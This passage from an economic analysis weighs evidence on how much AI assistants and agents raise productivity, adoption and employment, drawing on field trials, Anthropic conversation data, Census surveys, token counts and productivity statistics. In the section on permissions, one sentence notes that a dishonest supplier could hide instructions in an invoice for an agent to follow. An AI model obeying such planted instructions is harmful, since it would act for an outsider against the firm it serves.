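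The 109% rise in commits on GitHub may overstate the agents' effect, because programmers often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. As a check, the researchers looked at people who adopted Docker, a tool without AI that packages software, and found 23% more commits. Timing could explain up to 23 percentage points of the agents' increase. The average also counts occasional and prolific programmers equally. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter, who had made 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active, who had made about 21. Weighted by the number of commits, the increase is about 70%. The increase in releases varied by product, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for Codex and GitHub's own agent.

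The researchers found even less change in how much people use new software. New apps have multiplied on Apple's App Store and in Chrome's extension store since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces studied. Either the extra apps are poor or people have not discovered them yet, and the data cannot show which. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, which may be where agents help most.

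### Time savings estimated from Claude conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, puts the saving at 80% per task, about four times as much as the field trials of assistants. They produced the figure in four steps:

1. They sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude's chat service, using a method that protects users' privacy.
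2. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a competent professional with all the relevant background would need for the work without AI. The average was about 1.4 hours.
3. Claude estimated how long the user had spent, based on the length and number of messages and the likely time for reading and thinking.
4. They matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and took the median estimates for each task.

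To check step 2, they gave Claude descriptions of 1,000 programming jobs whose actual times had been recorded. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the programmers' own estimates, and Claude tended to guess too high. They couldn't check step 3 this way because nobody had recorded how long the users took. They told Claude to include relevant work done outside the chat, but the transcript doesn't show that work.

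Unrecorded work and failures can account for most of the difference from the field trials. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and Claude estimates that it took 18 with AI. If the user spends another 20 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls from 80% to 58%. If one attempt in three also fails and the user then does the work by hand, the average time rises to 68 minutes and the saving falls to 24%. The 20 minutes and the failure rate are assumptions, but neither is extreme. As BMO Economics notes, Anthropic has since lowered the growth estimate it based on these savings from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. The revision took into account tasks that Claude fails to complete.

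The choice of tasks inflates the figure further. People bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, and METR (2026) points out that the estimate applies the time saved to the whole category of work. Someone who gives Claude all the source material may get a memo five times faster, but Claude may hardly speed up memos in the same category that depend on phone calls and office politics.

People also do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR imagines an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour. Measured on the old mix of work, the engineer is 67% more productive. Chat records show only the new mix, which has four pull requests a day. On that mix, the gain appears to be 200%, because the same work would once have taken 24 hours. If the engineer's work has the most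 value when documents and pull requests stay in balance, the real gain is 124%.

Anthropic estimates that the average task in its sample would cost $55 in wages. Cutting the time by 80% would save $44, while cutting it by 20% would save $11, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

### A range for the gain per task

The table puts the main results on the same scale, assuming that working hours did not change where researchers counted output.

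| Evidence | Time saved per unit of work |
|---|---|
| Assistants: customer support | 12% |
| Assistants: code suggestions at three companies | 21% |
| Assistants: short writing and coding tasks | 40–56% |
| Early AI coding tools: METR's 2025 trial | 19% more time |
| Agents: METR's second trial | 4–18%, probably too low |
| Agents: merged pull requests at companies using Cursor | 28% |
| Agents: pull requests on GitHub | 40% |
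| Agents: releases on GitHub | 17% |
| Agents: standard chats at Alibaba | 17% |
| Claude conversations | 80%, too high |

A defensible estimate is that assistants save 10% to 25% in everyday work and 40% or more on short, well-defined tasks. Acemoglu's formula uses 27%, slightly above the everyday range.

For agents in software, a range of 15% to 40% is defensible. The lower end suits estimates of economic growth better because releases are closer than pull requests to what customers pay for. Programmers who hand over well-chosen tasks save much more on those tasks. The range may be out of date, since METR's second trial began in August 2025 and the GitHub data on agents end that December. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the increase in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025.

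Outside software, Alibaba's trial supports a saving of about 17% on the requests an agent could take and 3% on the whole workload. For office tasks that suit agents, a saving of 5% to 25% is a reasonable guess, but it is based on little more than this one trial of a 2024 system.

Any of these savings can also fail to reach a firm's accounts. Johnston and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that they did more tasks or different ones.

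## How wide is the gap between what AI could do and what it does, and do agents close it?

A saving of 15% or 40% on a task adds to growth only when people use AI for that task. Theoretical exposure, the share of work that AI could speed up substantially, is much larger than the share for which people use it. The difference has two parts, because people use AI for only some of the tasks that suit it, and even for those tasks they use it only some of the time. As a formula:

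share of work done with AI = theoretical exposure × share of exposed tasks for which people use AI at all × diffusion share

The diffusion share is the fraction of times people use AI when they do a task suited to it. Suppose AI could speed up 60% of the office work at a group of wholesalers. The clerks use it only for tasks that make up half of that work, and only one time in three when they do those tasks. AI then helps with 10% of the office work. Of the 50-point gap, 30 points come from tasks for which nobody uses AI, and 20 come from times when clerks do by hand the tasks they sometimes use it for.

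An AI company's records can show that people use AI for a task, but finding out how many do the same task without it takes a survey of workers.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure that they call observed exposure. They built it in four steps:

1. They took the tasks of about 800 occupations from O\*NET and added the 2023 β ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, in which a task counts half if the model would need extra software.
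2. They counted a task as covered if its rating was above zero and Anthropic's records contained enough work-related use of Claude for it.
3. They gave full weight to use in which Claude did the task itself and half weight to use in which Claude assisted a person.
4. They averaged the results over each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time people spend on them, and then over occupations, weighted by employment.

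A clerk might spend 40% of the day reconciling statements, 30% writing to suppliers and 30% counting stock. If Claude's users hand reconciliations over to it entirely but only get help with letters, the clerk's observed exposure is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%, because tasks Claude only helps with count half.

In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Office and administrative jobs had a theoretical exposure of 90%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry staff reached 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure because their tasks rarely appeared in the records. Authorising repeat prescriptions is fully exposed according to the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

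The 61-point gap in computing jobs is partly due to the weights, which count a task half as much when Claude assists as when it does the task itself. Observed exposure of 33% could therefore mean that people use Claude for 33% of the work, if it always does the task itself, or for 66%, if it always assists. Even if every programmer used Claude as an assistant for every suitable task, observed exposure would reach only about 47%. The half weight makes sense for estimating which jobs AI might replace, which was the aim, but it makes the figure a poor measure of how much work AI speeds up.

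The measure also depends on who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory found some support for their measure in the official employment projections, which are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, that link shrank by 45%. The records also leave out work that people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, so the measure can be too high or too low.

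Sorting conversations into tasks adds another error. The sorting software has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer's contract revision may be counted under "editing", and the legal task then looks untouched by AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Agents complicate the sorting further because, as Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller requests, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks.

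The ratings of what AI could do date from early 2023. New ratings could hardly raise the 94% for computing jobs, but they would probably raise the figures for many other jobs and so widen the gap.

In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey responses to the same people's use of Claude. Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were typically higher than the observed exposure of their occupation and lower than its theoretical exposure. Respondents use Claude often, and 30% work in computing, so their estimates are probably higher than those of the workforce as a whole would be.

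### How many people use AI for the tasks they do

The best evidence on the diffusion share comes from Bick and colleagues, who added questions on AI to a national survey of US workers. The survey software lists the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation. The worker marks the tasks they regularly do, then the ones for which they use generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the number of workers who use generative AI for it divided by the number who regularly do it.

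Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the study, the share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of tasks, but at least half in only 40% of occupations. Theoretical exposure accounts for between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks, depending on which exposure score is used.

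The adoption rate is still higher than the diffusion share, because someone who uses AI for one report in ten counts as a user. If 40% of the people who write a certain kind of report use AI, and they use it for half of those reports, the diffusion share is 20%. Hours of use give a rough idea of the difference. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

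### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI in firms. Every two weeks it writes to about 200,000 businesses with employees and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, which raised reported use a lot. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in September 2025, and about 30% in February 2026.

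*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more. The surveyed firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and in July it was just below that. It rose to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The consultancy's winter and spring figures agree with the 17% to 20% range in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

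Between those last two figures, an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in the question. The first result with the new wording was 24.2%, so the change seems to have had little effect. About one in ten firms answered the survey last winter, but that still gave about 117,000 responses.

Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and reports that more than half of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains what Ramp's index measures and what the consultancy McKinsey measures in the survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026).

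| Count | Period | Who is in it | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | US firms with employees | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Over 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
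| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the differences between surveys of firms to measurement. The Census figure counts a two-person plumbing business as much as a bank, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. For estimates of growth, figures weighted by employment are more useful than counts of firms because they are closer to the share of work within AI's reach.

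These figures don't measure how deeply firms use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms the Census Bureau counted as adopters used AI in only one to three business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing. Two-thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a few.

### Agents in the token record

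Of these surveys, only McKinsey's gives a separate figure for agents. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

A more direct record comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. Borri and colleagues use this record to study job postings, and they count a token as agentic if it belongs to a reply that ends in a tool call.

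| Month | Tokens processed (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

On OpenRouter, agentic tokens grew about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, while all other tokens grew nearly sixfold, so agents did not simply replace chat there. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers build software with models, so its mix of work differs from that of the wider economy.

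Token counts overstate the work that agents do, mainly because agents run in a loop and the model processes the whole record so far at every step. If each of 25 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 25,000 at the last, or 325,000 in total for 25,000 tokens of new material. A chatbot also reprocesses its conversation, but most conversations are shorter.

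In OpenRouter's own sample of requests from June to October 2026, an agent request took 48,282 tokens on average and a coding request 61,007, compared with 9,477 for everything else. Agent and coding requests together used two-thirds of the tokens, but these averages imply they made up only about a quarter of the requests. An agent can also make dozens of requests for one job, so agents' share of jobs is lower still. Agents also use tokens to look up things that a person would already know.

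Token use also doesn't closely follow the value of the work. In Anthropic's June report, conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations generally used more tokens. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn almost three times as much. The rise from 0.3% to 76.8% shows that developers have moved quickly from chat to agents, but agents may not do three-quarters of the work for which people use AI.

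### What slows adoption, and what agents change

**Integration with company systems.** Much of the exposure that Eloundou and colleagues found depended on software that connects a model to a firm's systems. Of the causes of slow adoption, integration is the one agents ease most. Standard connections cover many newer services, and an agent that can operate a screen can use some old programs that have no connection. Agents also help firms write the missing software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. But an agent can't look up records that exist only on paper, such as a delivery note in a warehouse.

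Agents make permissions harder to manage. An assistant needs no access to a firm's systems, because a person decides what to paste in. An agent needs accounts, and someone has to decide which records it may read and which it may change. The wholesaler's agent could find invoice 2219 only because the firm let it search the mailbox of a colleague on leave, which may also contain medical letters. A dishonest supplier could hide instructions in an invoice for the agent to follow. Read-only access limits the damage, but a person then has to make every change.

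Agents can reduce the checking needed for a single job, because a person checks once at the end of a chain of steps instead of after each one. They can still increase the total amount of checking across a company, because they produce so much more work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff respond by building tools that track what the agents are doing. Few firms use agents as heavily as Anthropic, but a clerk who has to approve 300 reconciled statements faces the same problem.

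**Liability.** Agents don't remove liability as a barrier to using AI. Bick and colleagues found low adoption in some work that involves care or safety, where they suspect that responsibility for mistakes limits the use of AI. An authorised person must take responsibility for a prescription whether a chatbot drafts it or an agent fills in the whole form. Agents may even add a difficulty. A person reads an assistant's text before sending it, but an agent with enough access can send a message that no employee has seen, so the firm has to work out who is responsible for it.

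A chatbot subscription costs an office worker's employer little, but an agent's bill grows with the number of steps it takes. McKinsey describes its respondents as "coming to grips with the costs of AI". The effect on adoption depends on the value of the job. In Anthropic's June report, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. A firm can easily justify the extra expense when an agent saves an hour of highly paid work, but agents are more likely to be too expensive for low-paid work. Model prices keep falling, but judging by OpenRouter's totals, firms have so far used the savings to run more agents for longer.

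**Reorganising work.** The gain from a chain of steps depends on letting an agent do several steps that used to belong to different people. A manager therefore has to redraw jobs, which no model has the authority to do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Agents increase the gain from reorganising without making it much easier. That may be one reason agents have spread at large organisations and not at small ones, which have fewer people to spare for a redesign.

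Much of what a clerk knows is not written down, such as which supplier always bills twice in March. Anthropic's June survey suggests that this knowledge matters. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated that the share of their work AI can do was about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked which tasks AI would never manage, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation.

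Agents help with knowledge that is written down but hard to find, since they can search thousands of messages. They may do worse than assistants when the knowledge exists only in people's heads, because a person has fewer chances to add it. In the same report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

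### Do agents close the gap or widen it?

The argument that agents close the gap depends on integration. If firms held back from AI mainly because it wasn't connected to the ledger, agents provide that connection, and they also take on coordination that a person used to do. In Gupta and Kumar's example, older measures might rate 80% of a paralegal's tasks as exposed but still treat the job as safe, because someone has to decide what to research first and carry the results into the memorandum. An agent given the research question can do both. Gupta and Kumar also imagine an accounts department in which one reviewer catches the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents.

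Gupta and Kumar support this with assumed adoption curves that run well ahead of what firms report. Their curve for New York, the slowest of their five regions, implies 48% adoption by the start of October 2026. The Census figure for all US firms was 24.6%, including firms that used only a chatbot. New York may well be ahead of the country, but probably not by that much.

Better evidence for this side comes from how people behave when they have an agent. Anthropic's June report rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that it decided more in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 types of output. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The difference remained even between sessions with the same model. So people hand over more work when the product lets them, even if the model is no better. Users of Claude Code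 are mostly technical, though, and may already have been more willing to delegate.

Agents can also widen the gap if they increase what AI could do faster than firms change what they do. At METR's estimated pace, the length of software task that agents can complete grew nearly eightfold between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026. The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, an increase of about two-fifths. These figures don't give the size of the gap, because task length and the share of firms are different quantities and nobody has rerated all the tasks in the economy for today's agents. But they make it likely that theoretical exposure has risen faster than use, especially outside software.

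Whether the gap is closing also depends on the measure. Suppose the share of work AI could do rises from 50% to 70%, while the share people use it for rises from 10% to 20%. The gap widens from 40 to 50 percentage points, but the share of suitable work for which people use AI rises from 20% to 29%. Use matters more than the gap for growth, and it has doubled, so AI's effect on output can grow rapidly even as the gap widens. A gap can also be narrow because AI can't do much of the work.

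### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Murugan and colleagues cite slow diffusion as one of the main reasons exposure and actual use differ. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better models, building useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption can only go as fast as organisations, habits and laws change, so a better model does little to speed it up. They expect adoption to take decades in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

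Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity, which brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners laid out their buildings around many small motors instead of just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. They also distrust headline adoption figures. In a 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

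One reply is that the gap exists mostly because AI can't yet do the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that an AI as capable as a human colleague would spread very fast, because it could read a firm's documents in minutes and would be easier to take on than a new employee. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in 2025, gave another reply, that people don't wait for institutions and that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots. The surveys partly support him. In Allen's figures, the rate of use among workers is more than twice the rate among firms, and Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it.

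Narayanan and Kapoor have the better explanation for the use of assistants. Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use AI. Workers who do the same task can mostly get the same models, so differences in what AI can do explain little of why some use it and others don't. Use was also higher than exposure scores predicted in occupations where people have a lot of freedom over how they work, and lower in clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues suspect that compliance rules, privacy rules and modest technology skills limit use in clerical jobs, and these are the kinds of obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

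Patel's argument is stronger for agents. Epoch AI's staff needed no one's permission when they tried to hand their own work to agents, but the agents still fell short of the standard for an employee. For work like that, theoretical exposure overstates what AI could do, so part of the apparent gap doesn't exist.

Firms that sell agents give some idea of what happens when there are fewer obstacles to using AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic's staff estimated that AI lets them do a suitable task in a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's staff do different jobs from most people and have reason to think well of its products. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that other firms could get more out of the models they already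 have.

In the Census series, the share of US firms using AI grew at a rate of about 8 percentage points a year between November 2025 and October 2026, and somewhat faster in the second half of that period. At the average pace, half of all US firms would use AI by late 2029. That would be much quicker than the spread of electric power through factories, but in this series a firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its accounts department around agents.

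## Do agents show up in productivity and employment data yet?

US labour productivity has grown faster since 2022 than in the 2010s, and economists disagree about whether AI has contributed. Official statistics don't record which firms use agents, so they can't separate the effect of agents from other causes. The best evidence specific to agents comes from job advertisements, and it concerns hiring, not output.

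### The dispute over 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that an AI effect had become visible. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although the economy had kept growing. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He concluded that the US was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but he wanted several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend.

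The official figure was lower than Brynjolfsson's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 2.2% in early March, and a revision later that month cut it to 2.1%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5%, closer to Brynjolfsson's number.

The longer record, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), gives growth rates in per cent a year for private businesses outside farming.

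| Period | Output | Hours worked | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Productivity growth in 2025, when companies began selling agents widely, was well above the 2007–19 average but slower than in 2024, and TFP growth fell by almost half. Growth might have been slower still without agents, but the slowdown doesn't fit well with the idea that the gains from AI began to appear that year.

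Economists at the Federal Reserve Board also doubt that AI explains the faster growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that came before generative AI spread. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the summer's figures came out. They still think it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

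Abdelrahman and Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) compares labour productivity with an index of total factor productivity (TFP) that also accounts for how hard firms are using their staff and machines. Since 2022 labour productivity has grown much faster than that index, which suggests that the gains came mainly from workers having more equipment and software. The letter also uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated chance that the US is in a fast period is 57% using labour productivity and 21% using TFP.

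They see some reason for optimism in the 1990s. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP in about mid-1996, and when they ran the model on data only up to 1997, its results were also inconclusive about whether a boom had begun. This shows that a boom can start with mixed signals. It would be better evidence about the present if they had also counted how often such signals were not followed by a boom.

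Philip Luck, an economist at a Washington think tank, rejects the comparison with the late 1990s in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output grew by about 5% a year between 1995 and 2000, compared with a norm of 3%. Since 2022 output growth has barely changed, and labour productivity has risen because firms have added far fewer hours. Luck thinks firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have been reducing the surplus since. He overstates the slowdown when he says hours are falling, since the official series shows them rising slightly in 2025. But hours hardly grew between 2000 and 2007 either, and productivity rose by 2.7% a year without generative AI.

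If AI is affecting productivity and hours, the effect should be largest in the industries that use it most. Luck tried six measures of industries' exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million Claude conversations, and none predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. The amount of surplus labour an industry had kept did predict the cut in hours. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI, but a few industries produced most of the national pickup and AI adoption explained little of it. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the result weakened when they changed their assumption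 about when AI became widespread.

These studies can say little about agents. Luck's industry productivity figures stop in 2024, when almost all business use of AI was through assistants.

### The 2026 figures

Productivity growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at an annualised 3.6%, then raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020, in the 8 December edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An annualised rate shows how much productivity would grow in a year at the same pace, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%.

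Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month despite strong GDP growth. But if firms hire few people for some other reason and sales hold up, output per hour also rises, without any new technology.

The revision of 1.3 percentage points in about five weeks also shows how hard an AI effect would be to spot. An effect the size of Acemoglu's estimate, less than 0.07 points a year, would be too small to detect in data this noisy. Even one ten times as large would take years to distinguish from ordinary swings.

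Other parts of the release are compatible with firms replacing labour. Over the year, productivity rose by 5.0% in non-financial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, where agents have fewer uses. Companies' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But that share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity, whatever the reason, and hourly pay after inflation rose by only 0.7% over the year.

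### Data centres and GDP

AI has clearly affected one part of the national accounts, investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces how the AI boom enters those accounts and gives data centres the central role.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $70 million goes on imported chips and servers and $30 million on American builders, engineers and materials. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $70 million, so GDP, which counts only what the country produces, rises by $30 million. The builders and engineers also work more hours, so output per hour barely changes. Building the data centre does not change how long the wholesaler's clerk takes to reconcile the March statement.

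Once the data centre opens, the AI services it sells to other businesses are like the flour in the baker's bread, so GDP doesn't count them twice. If the wholesaler pays $1,000 for an agent and then sells the same goods with the same staff, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the wholesaler's falls by the same amount.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect of the building boom by running the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without it. In the model, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, the boom raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Because the economy was already near full employment, the extra demand raised interest rates, which held back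 other investment, such as housing.

If GDP is 0.6% higher and employment about 0.3% higher, output per worker is only about 0.3% higher. Spread over the period since the boom began in 2024, that accounts for little of the pickup in productivity. The gain could also reverse, since in the model an end to the boom and the share-price gains would undo roughly the same amount.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a much larger estimate from Furman, that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That figure compares the growth in spending with the growth in GDP. Unlike the simulation, it doesn't subtract imports or account for what people would have built instead. The simulation may err in the other direction. Furman warns in *What If?*, the page that describes the method,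 that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses and can understate effects.

None of this includes the time AI saves its users. Furman believes such gains have begun to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's talk of a harvest rests on an idea he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, that AI, like electricity, brings its benefits only after firms reorganise. Statisticians count the hours spent on retraining and redesigning jobs as labour, but mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms reorganise and rises later, in a J-shaped curve.

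A J-curve makes early figures for productivity growth too low and later ones too high. Suppose the wholesaler's office produces £50,000 of services a week from 1,000 hours of work. For a year, staff spend 40 of those hours a week writing down procedures and deciding what the agents may change. Output falls to £48,000 a week, so measured productivity falls by 4%, although nobody has become worse at the job. When the reorganisation ends, agents let the office produce 5% more than at the start, or £52,500 a week. Measured productivity then rises by 9.4% from its low point, nearly twice the real gain.

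The theory is hard to disprove, since weak productivity fits the first phase and strong productivity fits the second. But it does predict that firms that reorganise early will first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them. It would count against the theory if early adopters stayed level with other firms for years after they had finished reorganising, or if productivity rose just as fast in firms that had changed nothing.

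If 2023 and 2024 were the years of investment, productivity growth should have been weak then and faster afterward. Instead, national productivity growth reached 3.0% in 2024 and then slowed. The theory could still hold if the gains come later, or if the investment costs were too small to show in national data.

Luck also objects that capital growth has slowed since 2013–19, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in a new technology unless statisticians are missing much of it. The J-curve assumes this kind of missing investment, so the objection isn't decisive. The comparison also depends on the baseline period. In the bureau's series, capital input grew by 2.7% in 2025, slightly faster than the 2.4% average for 2007–19.

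### What executives report

In the survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, most firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives forecast that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain works out to just under half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

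The executives use AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, so they may not be good judges of what it will do. They also answered before most of the growth in agent use. Their employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

American executives surveyed by the Atlanta and Richmond Feds were somewhat more positive. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that executives reported positive effects from AI and expected larger ones, particularly in finance and high-skill services, though measured gains were again smaller than perceived ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If so, AI doesn't explain why hours have grown so slowly, and its effect should appear as faster output growth, but output growth over the past year has been ordinary.

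### Agents and job advertisements

The study most specific to agents avoids asking firms anything. No public record shows how much each company uses agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred it from share prices, on the reasoning that investors know something about which firms agents will affect. They proceeded as follows:

1. They calculated the weekly growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, the service whose records show agents' rising share of AI use.
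2. For each listed US company, they measured how its share price moved in weeks when that growth was high or low, after allowing for the movement of the whole market. They used 26 weeks of data at a time.
3. They counted the company's new job advertisements, using data from the firm Lightcast. The final sample has 34.8 million advertisements from 1,784 companies, about 18% of all the US postings in the data.
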